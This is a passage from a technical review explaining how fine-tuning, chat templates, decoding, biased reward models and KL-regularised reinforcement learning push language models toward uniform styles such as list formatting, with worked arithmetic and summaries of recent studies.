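A style can also dominate a model's output without being common in its training data. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, using bare requests such as "Write a story." At least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "clockmaker" and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3% of the stories, and just over half featured a lighthouse. One of the four models came from the Olmo 3 family, whose training data is public. Just under 4% of the 78,958 stories in its post-training data contained any of the 11 words. The rate was 3.0% in the SFT data,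 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement-learning data.

Copying overall frequencies can't produce this result. But SFT copies the answers that follow a particular kind of prompt, and the 4% is a share of all stories, whatever the user asked for. About three quarters of these stories came from logs of real conversations, and many were fan fiction. If the few bare requests for a story in the data usually led to stories about lighthouse keepers, the model could still be matching its data.

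Another possible explanation, from Hamilton and Mimno, is that alignment training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content and towards the harmless stories that remain. This would raise the share of stories with the 11 words, but only to about 39%, even if it ruled out nine tenths of the training stories and none of those with the 11 words.

Character names show the same concentration across many more models. For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) generated 44,782 stories with 20 models in four languages. When the models named characters freely, each model's most common name went to more than a fifth of its characters on average. Two characters drawn at random from a model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time, about as often as if the names had been drawn evenly from a list of 14. In French, 16.6%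 of characters were called Leo, a name that accounts for 0.7% of births. Birth records are only a rough standard for fiction. The study also tested finished models, so it can't show how much of the concentration came from SFT.

Telling a model to avoid its 20 most frequent names reduced collisions to about 1.6%, but other names then became common, such as Hemlock for one of Google's Gemma models. Asking for several sets with stated probabilities and drawing one at random cut collisions by 89%, which shows that the models could produce a wider range of names.

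### Chat templates

Developers usually wrap each fine-tuning example in a chat template, fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. Because these markers accompany almost every example answer, a model can learn to treat them as a cue to answer in the same way. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave five instruction-tuned models the same requests with and without their templates. The answers were less varied with the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. When Llama 3 8B Instruct completed short stories, the template halved the average difference in meaning between its completions, from 0.38 to 0.19.

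Without the template, a model is being used in a format it wasn't fine-tuned on, so this comparison alone doesn't show that SFT exaggerates anything. In a further experiment, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller Llama model twice on the same dataset, with and without the template, and then tested each version in the format it had learned. The version trained without the template produced more varied output on eight of nine tasks. Both versions learned from the same answers, so an imbalance in those answers can't explain the difference.

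Making a third of the training data plain text without a template increased variety only marginally. Removing the template from a model trained with it restored variety, but the model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 31% to 16%.

### From a lead to near-uniformity

Decoding is the procedure that picks each token from the model's probabilities. A common setting is the temperature T, which changes the probabilities before the choice:

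q_T(a) = q(a)^(1/T) / Σ q(b)^(1/T)

Sampling at temperature T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At T = 0.5, each probability is squared and rescaled, so a 70% share of lists becomes 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84%. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, makes it 100%. A model that matched its training data exactly would therefore have a collision ratio of 1.27 at T = 0.5 and 1.72 under greedy decoding. Testing whether SFT itself amplified a style requires sampling at T = 1.

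Some software also discards unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, a minority style with 30% probability can still be sampled, but it never is once the majority style reaches 90%.

This arithmetic assumes that a single token decides the layout. Suppose instead that a list can start with any of seven tokens, each with a probability of 10%, and prose always starts with the same token, at 30%. Greedy decoding then always produces prose, and sampling at T = 0.5 produces it 56% of the time. Low temperatures favour the most common opening token, which may not belong to the majority style.

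People don't always choose the most likely next word when they write. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) compared human writing with the output of beam search, a method that looks for highly probable sequences. The human text had a much lower average probability per token. Searching for the most probable answer can therefore make a model more predictable than the people who wrote its training examples, even if its probabilities are accurate.

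Raising the temperature above 1 has the reverse effect, but it can shrink a lead but not reverse it. At T = 2, the 70% share of lists falls to 60%. The side effects are worse when the alternatives are rarer, as Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, a study of 14 models. At one point in a story, they tried possible next tokens as far down as rank 80,000, let the model finish each version and had another model judge whether the result made sense. Acceptable tokens were mixed with nonsensical ones far down the ranking. A higher temperature therefore moves much of the probability it takes from likely tokens to nonsensical ones, and no cutoff by rank can separate these from the acceptable tokens.

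Banayeeanzade and colleagues also prove that these losses multiply across steps. If a cutoff keeps 90% of the acceptable continuations at each of 20 steps, only about 12% of the acceptable answers can still be generated. Chat templates make the problem harder to fix. Yun and colleagues found that raising the temperature added less variety when the template was present.

### The missing response curve

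The most direct test of amplification would be to fine-tune copies of one model on datasets in which 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the answers are lists, keep everything else the same, and plot the share of lists in the outputs at T = 1 against their share in the training data. Copying would give a diagonal line, while amplification would give a curve that rises above it once lists pass 50%. No published study appears to have done this with two equally good styles.

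The nearest test of copying is in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), which describes fine-tuning models on prompts that ask for a number drawn from a particular distribution. One of its two methods is ordinary SFT on many numbers drawn from that distribution. The training improved the models' sampling, and the gains carried over to other open-ended random choices. However, these prompts asked for randomness, whereas a question about descaling a kettle doesn't indicate that 30% of the answers should be prose.

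*Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026) does report a response curve, but for a different kind of imbalance. The researchers trained a small model called BabyBERTa on examples of a simple rule, varying the proportion that broke it, to test a linguistic theory that learners adopt a rule only if its exceptions stay below a threshold. The model's accuracy declined gradually as exceptions became more common, with no sudden drop at the threshold. If style works the same way, a slightly larger majority of lists in the training data should lead a model to write slightly more lists, not to switch suddenly to lists alone. The analogy is loose because prose, unlike an exception to a rule, doesn't count as an error.

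Even a perfectly diagonal curve would show only that a model reproduces the proportions in its data. Skobelev and colleagues compare the model with the source of its fine-tuning data, which may be a few prolific contributors who prefer lists. If an even split would serve users best, a model that exactly reproduces the 70:30 split has a collision ratio of 0.58/0.50 = 1.16 against that goal, and more answers from the same contributors will not lower it. Preference training can add a separate gap that more data need not close, because the policy that is optimal under a reward model may differ from the demonstrators' distribution.

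## How reward models come to score the common style higher

A reward model may score the most common style higher for several reasons. Most raters may prefer the style itself, they may favour whatever reads as familiar, or the style may often appear in answers they chose for other reasons. The fitted score can look the same in each case, even if no rater in the last case cared about style.

### One score for people who disagree

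Suppose that raters prefer lists to prose in 70% of comparisons between otherwise similar answers. The fitted score for lists is then higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The score r(x, y) depends on the prompt and the answer but not on the person, so lists score higher for everyone, including people who would rather have prose. A reward model can learn that prose suits a letter of condolence, because the prompt mentions the letter, but it can't score the same answer differently for two people who type the same question and want different layouts.

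The lead accurately reflects how many raters prefer lists, but not how much each rater cares. Suppose that 70% of raters find lists better by one point of satisfaction, and 30% find prose better by five. Prose then gives more satisfaction on average (0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8 points), but if everyone picks the layout they like more, the reward model still scores lists 0.85 higher. Halpern and colleagues explain that, in general, two populations can produce identical win rates and still differ in how much they gain from each answer, unless the chance of choosing an answer rises linearly with its advantage.

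Equal scores are also ambiguous, because they may mean that raters don't care which layout they get, or that half strongly want lists and half strongly want prose. One comparison per rater can't distinguish these cases. According to work that Halpern and colleagues survey, two comparisons per rater can be enough to recover the mix of preferences, under some assumptions about how those preferences are structured.

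With three layouts, a single score can fail even to describe the votes. Suppose that a third of raters rank lists above tables above prose, a third rank tables above prose above lists, and a third rank prose above lists above tables. Lists then beat tables by two to one, tables beat prose by two to one, and prose beats lists by two to one. The Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score, and so predicts an even split for every pair when no pair splits evenly. (In general the fit ranks answers by their average win rate against the others in the pool, which near-copies can distort.)

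Much of the disagreement in real datasets is about taste. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. Leaving aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The researchers sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Length played a part in 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, format in 20% and 32%, and errors in the answers in only 14% and 24%.

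Developers often make such splits look larger before they fit the reward model. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems reduce several raters' judgements of a pair to one label by majority vote. If three raters from the 70:30 population judge each pair, lists win the vote 78% of the time, which raises their lead from 0.85 to 1.29. With five raters per pair, the lead is 1.64. The lead grows even though the raters' preferences are the same, because majority voting gives the minority less weight in the data.

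Zhang and colleagues saw a similar loss of information in trained reward models. They trained one model to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 helpfulness ratings after the usual aggregation across annotators. Its scores for two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when the annotators agreed about which was better, 1.34 when they had strong preferences in opposite directions, and 0.86 when most of them had rated the answers equal. The model therefore scored the answers in contested pairs almost as far apart as those in agreed pairs. Training on every individual rating did not solve the problem, although in theory it should let a Bradley–Terry model predict something close to the actual split among annotators.

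*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* reports how averaging preferences harms smaller groups in a controlled setting. Standard RLHF reached an alignment accuracy of 46.9%, with a gap of 15.9 percentage points between the best- and worst-served groups. A method that kept the groups' preferences separate raised accuracy to 67.9% and cut the gap to 9.6 points. The setting had no noise, so careless rating can't explain the failure. But it was also artificial, so it is weaker evidence of how large the loss is in commercial systems.

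### Raters who favour familiar text

Pooling gives lists a lead only if more raters want them. A different explanation allows a lead even when lists have no advantage beyond being usual. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have met before, and to judge text that is easy to read as more truthful. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) proposes that these tendencies produce a typicality bias in comparison data, and models the reward as

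r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness. The reference model π_ref is a pretrained base model, and the probability it assigns to the answer is a proxy for how typical the text is. The noise term ε(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when a rater compares two answers to the same prompt. The weight α measures the bias. If α is positive, the more typical of two equally useful answers gets the higher score.

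The researchers tested this model on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, then fitted a logistic model that predicted which answer had the higher helpfulness rating from the difference in typicality. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when the difference in typicality was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below.

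A second fit, which used all 28,283 pairs and added the difference in correctness as a predictor, gave slightly lower values of α (0.46 and 0.49). The association between typicality and helpfulness is therefore well established in this dataset, but it is harder to say how much of it is bias.

Two answers with the same correctness rating can still differ in length, completeness, clarity, tone and layout, and raters may care about all of these. Length is a particular concern. Later words are usually easier to predict because they have more context, so a longer answer may have a higher average probability per token. People also tend to choose longer answers. In about 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' replies, *From Lists to Emojis* found that preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. Raters who like detail could therefore produce a positive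 α without favouring familiar text.

Some of the association may also reflect real quality. A base model gives low probability to garbled, repetitive or irrelevant sentences, which readers have good reason to dislike. The correctness rating may not capture these faults, and the fit would then count readers' dislike of them as typicality bias.

A broader check in *Verbalized Sampling* has the same weakness, because it did not match the answers on anything. Across four datasets, five base models assigned a higher probability to the preferred answer in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. GPT-4 labeled one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, and agreement there was 57.5% to 60.2%, higher than on a set of summaries that people had judged. Human psychology therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless GPT-4 has picked up the same habit from human text.

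The estimate of 0.57 also can't be applied directly to lists, because it was fitted to the average log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. Using it in the formula anyway gives a style with a 70:30 majority a lead of 0.57 × 0.85, or 0.48, so otherwise indifferent raters would choose that style 62% of the time. But over a 300-token answer, the 0.85 difference in log probability between the two layouts averages less than 0.003 per token, which implies a lead of about 0.002. Lists would gain noticeably only if their wording were easier to predict throughout. The data therefore show that raters favoured text that was predictable word by word, which is different from favouring the more common layout.

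A more direct test would show raters the same content in two layouts, across many kinds of question, and check whether they favour lists most where lists are most common. If they do, even a reward model that estimates raters' preferences perfectly will keep their typicality bias, as Skobelev and colleagues point out.

### Preferences that come from the underlying language model

Developers normally build a reward model by training an existing language model further on comparisons. Some of the starting model's leanings survive this training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They used prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a possible answer. In Gemma-based models,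 an average of five of the ten highest-scoring tokens concerned relationships, such as "Love", and none concerned personal achievement or freedom. In Llama-based models, an average of 3.67 concerned relationships and 2.33 concerned achievement or freedom.

The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the Gemma and Llama models gave to these words before any reward training. To rule out differences in the comparisons as the cause, the researchers trained their own reward models from both families with identical data and settings. The difference appeared again and persisted when they varied the source and amount of data.

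In an earlier paper, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) found that reward models overvalue frequent tokens, and suggested that this bias may come from the base model. If so, a common style could score higher even if the raters had no typicality bias. However, these studies mostly looked at single words, and how often a word appears is only loosely comparable with how often a layout appears.

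Weak evidence suggests the same happens with formatting. *From Lists to Emojis* describes a reward model trained on a dataset from which every comparison containing bold text had been removed. The model still chose the bold version of an answer over an otherwise identical plain one 57.5% of the time. This preference plausibly came from the language model it was built on, which already used a lot of bold text. With 200 test pairs, though, 57.5% is only just distinguishable from chance.

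### Features that accompany the chosen answers

A reward model must score answers no rater has seen, so it has to learn which features go with being chosen. Suppose raters care only about completeness, and lists are the more complete answer in 65.5% of the pairs where just one answer is a list. A reward model that detected layout but not completeness would score lists higher by ln(0.655/0.345), or 0.64, while one that measured completeness perfectly would add nothing for being a list. Layout is easy to detect and completeness is hard, so a real reward model is likely to give lists some credit for their layout when raters were choosing them for completeness.

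A reward model scores every answer with the same parameters, so a strong pattern in some comparisons can also override raters' preferences in others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof of this for reward models that add up weighted features of an answer. Even if every annotator prefers one answer to another, the fitted model may rank the second higher, because a pattern across many other comparisons has more influence on the weights.

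A reward model can learn to favor a style from few examples when nothing in the data contradicts them. *From Lists to Emojis* trained a reward model on 71,600 comparisons with all lists removed, and it scored the list version of an answer higher 51% of the time. Adding about 100 pairs in which the list version always won, or 0.14% of the data, raised this to 71.5%. Raising the share of such pairs to 0.7% brought the figure to 77.5%, and 1.4% brought it to 79.5%. Most of the effect came from the first hundred pairs, probably because they were the model's only evidence about lists. Ordinary data also contain pairs in which the list version lost, so the same number of added pairs should have less effect there.

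Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for this effect in reward models that developers use. They tested length, structure (list formatting), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite an answer to each of 100 questions to add the feature while changing as little else as possible. The model then rewrote the result without the feature, so that both versions in each pair were rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority's preference counted as the human choice.

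Four reward models and three commercial language models judged the same pairs. The models chose the list version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Across the five features, their choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models conflicted with the majority more than half the time. A feature's presence correlated on average +0.36 with the reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's, so the model tended to choose versions with these features, while people tended slightly to avoid them.

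All four reward models were trained on a collection called Skywork, and Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its comparisons. When only one of the two answers had list formatting, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A reward model that only copied the jargon imbalance would choose the more technical answer about 54% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with how often the models disagreed with human judges. The researchers conclude that the models exaggerated a slight pattern in their data. They describe the Skywork choices as human, but *Verbalized Sampling* classifies the labels as hybrid, so some of the imbalance may have come from AI judges.

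For lists, by contrast, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in only about 15% of pairs, and the models picked the list version about as often as people did. Some conflict is unavoidable, because even if 70% of people prefer lists, a majority of three raters will favour prose 22% of the time. The rise in the preference for lists from 65.5% in the training data to nearly 90% in the test is therefore weak evidence that the models exaggerate people's preference. In the training data, the answers also differed in content, which often mattered more than layout. Once the rewriting had removed most of those differences, layout had more influence on both people and the models.

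### A repair that can overshoot

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the unwanted preferences by training the reward models further on counterfactual examples. They selected comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, leaving the chosen answer unchanged. They mixed in ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena to keep the data realistic.

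| Feature | What the rewriting added | Change in conflict with the human majority (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | wordier phrasing | −3.4 |
| Structure | list formatting | +4.7 |
| Jargon | technical terms | −17.1 |
| Sycophancy | agreement with the user | +3.8 |
| Vagueness | broad, unspecific claims | −22.8 |

Average conflict fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. The average gap between how often the models and people chose the rewritten version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points.

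The method worsened results for structure and sycophancy because it can only teach the reward model to score a feature lower. Every new pair puts the feature in the losing answer. This helps with jargon, which the models had overvalued. But the models' scores for lists already matched people's preferences, and the extra examples moved them away. For two equally good styles, it would be safer to have each style win equally often, which should weaken the link between layout and score without reversing it.

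Other corrections have gone wrong in similar ways. *From Lists to Emojis* compares a reward model with a later version trained to remove several biases, but not format biases. The later version chose lists 84% of the time, up from 68.5%.

Trying to remove a reward model's preference for long answers can make it penalise them. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, each with one incorrect answer and one correct answer, which was either concise or wordy. An older model picked the correct answer 49.5% of the time when it was concise and 83.7% when it was wordy. Four newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, did worse when the correct answer was wordy. One of them picked it 81.2% of the time when it was concise and 56.2% when it was wordy.

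### The writing styles of particular language models

A style can also be a whole manner of writing that belongs to one language model. Comparison datasets contain many machine-written answers, so a reward model may learn to recognise the manner of the models that often won. Fein and colleagues tested for this with 4,800 answers from 24 language models. For each answer y to a prompt x, they calculated

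Δs_m(x, y) = s_m(y | x) − median of s_p(y | x) over the other models p

where s_m is the log probability that language model m gives the answer, divided by its length in bytes. Subtracting the median removes the part of predictability that most models share. A high value means that the text is unusually typical of model m, not that it is typical in general, so the measure captures something other than the typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*.

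The researchers calculated this measure for ten models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and correlated it with the scores from the five reward models. The correlations were weak on average, with absolute values between 0.08 and 0.12, but some were much larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. For Llama 2 7B, the correlation was −0.21 with one reward model's scores and +0.16 with another's.

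These preferences are for particular models more than for whole families. The reward model with the correlation of 0.37 for Qwen2.5-7B had a correlation of −0.20 for the smallest model in the same series. Reward models also didn't consistently favour the model they were built on. One built on Qwen3-8B had a correlation of 0.06 with that model's style and 0.17 with Llama 3.1 8B's.

The analysis didn't control for quality. If Qwen2.5-7B writes better answers than most of the others, text that resembles its output may deserve higher scores. Quality is a weaker explanation for why some reward models score that text higher and others score it lower, because the same text can't be both better and worse. Fein and colleagues also found that no single direction in the reward models' internal activations captured the style preference, so the simple correction they used for length is unlikely to remove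 it.

### Whose preference the score records

A lead of 0.85 for lists may reflect what most people want, or it may come from a few prolific raters who always choose lists, like the five contributors who skewed the dataset in the earlier example. Such raters can make lists win 70% of the comparisons even when lists would win only 29%, and trail by 0.91, if each person counted equally. A developer can tell the difference only by recording who made each comparison.

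Datasets labelled by AI judges can also contain preferences that people don't have. According to *From Lists to Emojis*, GPT-4's format preferences were usually stronger than people's, and only GPT-4 favoured emojis and links. The instructions may matter too, since format preferences were weaker in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness separately, than in datasets labelled with one overall verdict.

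The choice of answers to compare, like the choice of raters, can lead a reward model to score the common style higher. If a strong model wrote most of the lists and a weak one wrote most of the prose, raters who don't care about layout would still prefer the lists for their content. Writing each answer in both layouts removes most of this problem.

The human judgements that Bharadwaj and colleagues collected do well on these checks. The two answers in each pair had nearly the same content, and no participant in the study of lists could judge more than three pairs. The preference for lists in that study therefore looks like a real majority preference, whereas the reward models' preference for jargon looks like a side effect of their training data. The participants were experienced online workers in the United States and Britain who judged answers to single-sentence questions in English, so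 the result may not hold for other readers or longer tasks. Taking the majority vote also understates disagreement. If a fifth of individual judgements favoured prose, the majority of three judgements would still favour lists about 90% of the time.

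## How reinforcement learning widens the gap between equally good styles

A reward model that scores lists 0.85 higher than prose changes what an assistant writes only once reinforcement learning trains the policy to earn higher scores. The size of the change depends heavily on the KL penalty, which can hold the share of lists near 70% or let it rise to almost 100%. Lists can also become more common when both styles earn the same score, because of how the updates work and because each relies on a small sample of answers.

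### The best policy under a KL penalty

The RLHF objective is the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy, and it has an exact solution. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, sets out a short proof. For a single prompt, define the distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rewriting the objective in terms of π* gives

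J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second costs nothing only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. It takes each answer's reference probability, multiplies it by exp(r/β) and rescales the results. For any two answers, Z cancels:

log[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this equation to work out when the best policy is varied. Suppose the SFT model writes lists 70% of the time, all lists earn the same score, and all prose answers do too. The table gives the share of lists under the best policy.

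| Score lead for lists | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.01 | 70% | 72% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 72% | 86% | over 99.99% |
| 0.85 | 84% | 99.99% | over 99.99% |

If the two styles score equally, the split stays at 70:30 whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that a weaker penalty therefore doesn't help prose catch up. If one style scores higher, the strength of the penalty matters a great deal, because the difference in scores is divided by β and then exponentiated. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a score difference of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring of two initially equally likely answers more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

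A strong penalty helps preserve the rare style, but it also keeps the common style in the majority even when the rare one scores somewhat higher. Prose becomes as common as lists only if it scores β ln(0.7/0.3) higher, which is 0.85 at β = 1 and 0.085 at β = 0.1. At β = 1, prose that scores 0.5 higher still makes up only 41% of responses. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of reversal in a small simulation with two good regions, one likelier under the reference policy and the other better rewarded. According to the equation, the switch should happen at β ≈ 0.132, and the trained policy did switch to the better-rewarded region as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10.

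"Equal scores" has to mean that every answer gets the same score, not only that the styles have the same average. Suppose every list scores 0, while half the prose answers score 1 and half score −1. Both styles average 0, but the best policy raises the share of prose to 40% at β = 1 and 62% at β = 0.5, because the exponential adds more weight to the prose answers that score 1 than it removes from those that score −1. A style whose scores vary widely can therefore gain on one whose scores are consistent.

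Typicality bias adds a third case. If the reward contains a term α log π_ref(y), as *Verbalized Sampling* proposes, the best policy becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β)

The ratio between two equally useful styles then becomes (0.7/0.3)^(1 + α/β). If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the share of lists rises from 70% to 84%, the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.5. For a 300-token answer, the measured bias gives lists a lead of only about 0.0016 in reward. That is negligible at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.001 it raises their share to 92%.

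The same formula shows how a preference can override a request. Suppose that the SFT model writes prose for 95% of the users who ask for it, that a list still adds 0.85 to the reward, and that ignoring the request subtracts 0.5. A list then scores 0.35 higher than prose. The best policy gives a list to 7% of these users at β = 1, to 64% at β = 0.1 and to 98% at β = 0.05. At low β, a model that began by following nearly all such requests would end up treating lists as required, even with the same reward and data.

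### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, judge the best policy against a different goal. They want the model's answers to have the same proportions as people's preferences, so that if raters choose lists over prose 70% of the time, the model writes lists 70% of the time. At β = 1, the share of lists under standard RLHF is instead

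p = p_ref p_rew / [p_ref p_rew + (1 − p_ref)(1 − p_rew)]

Here p_ref is the reference policy's share of lists and p_rew is the proportion of comparisons that lists win. The trained policy's share of lists equals p_rew only if the reference policy uses lists half the time. When p_ref and p_rew are both 70%, the trained policy's share is 84%, because the formula in effect counts the majority twice, once from the demonstrations and once from the comparisons.

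Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the policy virtually ignores a minority preference. The style most raters prefer can also lose. If the reference policy writes lists 99% of the time and 70% of raters prefer prose, the trained policy writes prose only 2.3% of the time, even with a reward model that records preferences perfectly. Replacing the KL divergence with another measure from the same general family doesn't help, because the reference policy still appears in the solution. Removing the penalty altogether is worse, because the policy then gives the same answer all the time even if raters prefer it by only 51:49.

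Their experiments used Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B. For each prompt, they sampled two answers and calculated how the reference policy divided its probability between them. The split was usually close to 100:0, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more even. Preference collapse should occur under this condition.

It is weaker evidence about styles, though. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length explains much of the imbalance, because every additional token lowers the probability of an answer. If each extra token halves it, an answer that is 20 tokens longer is about a million times less likely. But there are far more possible long answers, so long answers as a group can still be common. A reference policy can therefore give two particular answers very different probabilities while writing lists and prose equally often.

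Whether a model should match the votes is also debatable. If 70% of users like lists and 30% like prose, a model that always writes lists satisfies 70% of them, while one that picks a layout at random in those proportions satisfies 58% (0.7² + 0.3²). Matching makes more sense where users want variety or where the model's answers are supposed to represent a population's opinions. A user who prefers prose would gain more from a model that writes prose when asked than from one that matches the votes.

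### How a lead grows during training

With unlimited time and a perfectly flexible model, training would end at the best policy. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) study how the policy changes during training. They argue that maximising the average reward inevitably makes a policy concentrate on a few outcomes, even when others are equally good.

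In their simplified model, a policy chooses among a few outcomes. Each outcome i has one adjustable number zᵢ, and its probability is pᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/Σ exp(zₖ). Its advantage aᵢ is its reward minus the policy's current average reward. If training follows the slope of the average reward in very small steps, zᵢ changes at the rate pᵢaᵢ. The factor pᵢ is there because the policy learns about an outcome only when it produces it. Subtracting the rates for two outcomes gives the theorem:

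d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

A policy might write a correct answer as a list with probability 0.6, a correct answer in prose with probability 0.3 and a wrong answer with probability 0.1. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the average reward is 0.9, so both correct styles have an advantage of 0.1. The log-ratio of lists to prose therefore grows at a rate of 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The gap widens because lists were already more likely, even though both styles get the same reward.

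Lists can gain on prose even when prose earns a slightly higher reward. If correct prose earns 1.05, its advantage is 0.135 against 0.085 for lists, but the log-ratio of lists to prose still grows at 0.6 × 0.085 − 0.3 × 0.135 ≈ 0.01. The higher reward for prose starts to reverse this only later, when there are fewer wrong answers.

Sinha and colleagues describe the equal-reward case as a feedback loop that makes the leading outcome grow exponentially relative to the others, but in the example above, their equation makes the ratio of lists to prose grow with the square root of time. The advantage of a correct answer equals the share of answers that are still wrong, so the drift slows as the policy improves. The ratio rises from 2:1 to 4:1 after about 60 units of the theorem's time, when 1% of answers are wrong. It reaches 10:1 after about 550 units, when 0.1% are wrong, and would take roughly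 60,000 units to reach 100:1. The ratio has no upper limit, so collapse is inevitable in this model if training never stops.

### When the drift stops

If every outcome earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the ratio between styles doesn't change. For example, a policy that makes no mistakes and chooses only between two equally rewarded layouts would keep its 70:30 split. The ratio drifts only when some outcomes, such as wrong answers, earn less reward than others.

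Whether the gap widens also depends on how an update changes the model's probabilities. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, analyse training with the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how types spread through a population. Under that equation, the log-ratio changes at a rate of rᵢ − rⱼ, regardless of how common each outcome is. The example's two correct styles therefore keep their 2:1 ratio, growing from 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.67 and 0.33 as the wrong answers disappear. (Sinha and colleagues describe this rule in their abstract, but the theorem they prove is about the other one.) A real language model has billions of parameters that affect many answers at once, so neither equation describes it exactly.

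A KL penalty changes the picture more fundamentally, because it adds a force that pulls the policy back. In the replicator version, the full equation is

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = rᵢ − rⱼ − β[log(pᵢ/pⱼ) − log(π_ref,i/π_ref,j)]

Setting the left-hand side to zero gives the same ratio as the best policy. With equal rewards, any positive β will eventually bring a policy that has drifted from 2:1 to 4:1 back to 2:1, and β determines only how quickly. Sinha and colleagues concede that the penalty opposes the pressure, but say that developers must tune it carefully. Careful tuning is certainly necessary when one style scores higher, but less clearly so when the scores are equal, at least if the model can represent the best policy.

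Dymetman explains why that last condition matters, using a reward of 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one. Without a penalty, a policy that always gives the same valid answer gets as much reward as one that gives a wide range of them. Some recent training methods drop the penalty. With a small penalty, the best policy is the reference policy with its invalid answers removed and the proportions among the valid ones unchanged, though an actual model may be unable to produce exactly that distribution.

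A small example from the same paper has five possible answers, three of them valid. One policy nearly preserves the original proportions but gives invalid answers 7% of the time. Another gives a single valid answer 88% of the time and invalid ones only 2% of the time. If the model can learn only these two policies, the objective favours the varied one when β is above about 0.064 and the narrow one when β is below that. It favours the narrow policy at low β because the model can't keep the variety without also making more mistakes.

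### Sampling noise

The equations so far describe average updates, but each training step uses only a few answers. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a policy uses two styles equally often, a group of 16 answers splits evenly between them only about 20% of the time. In the rest, one style appears more often, and if all the answers in that style are correct, that style receives more reinforcement. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves more generally that a finite batch can always over-represent one of several equally likely correct answers.

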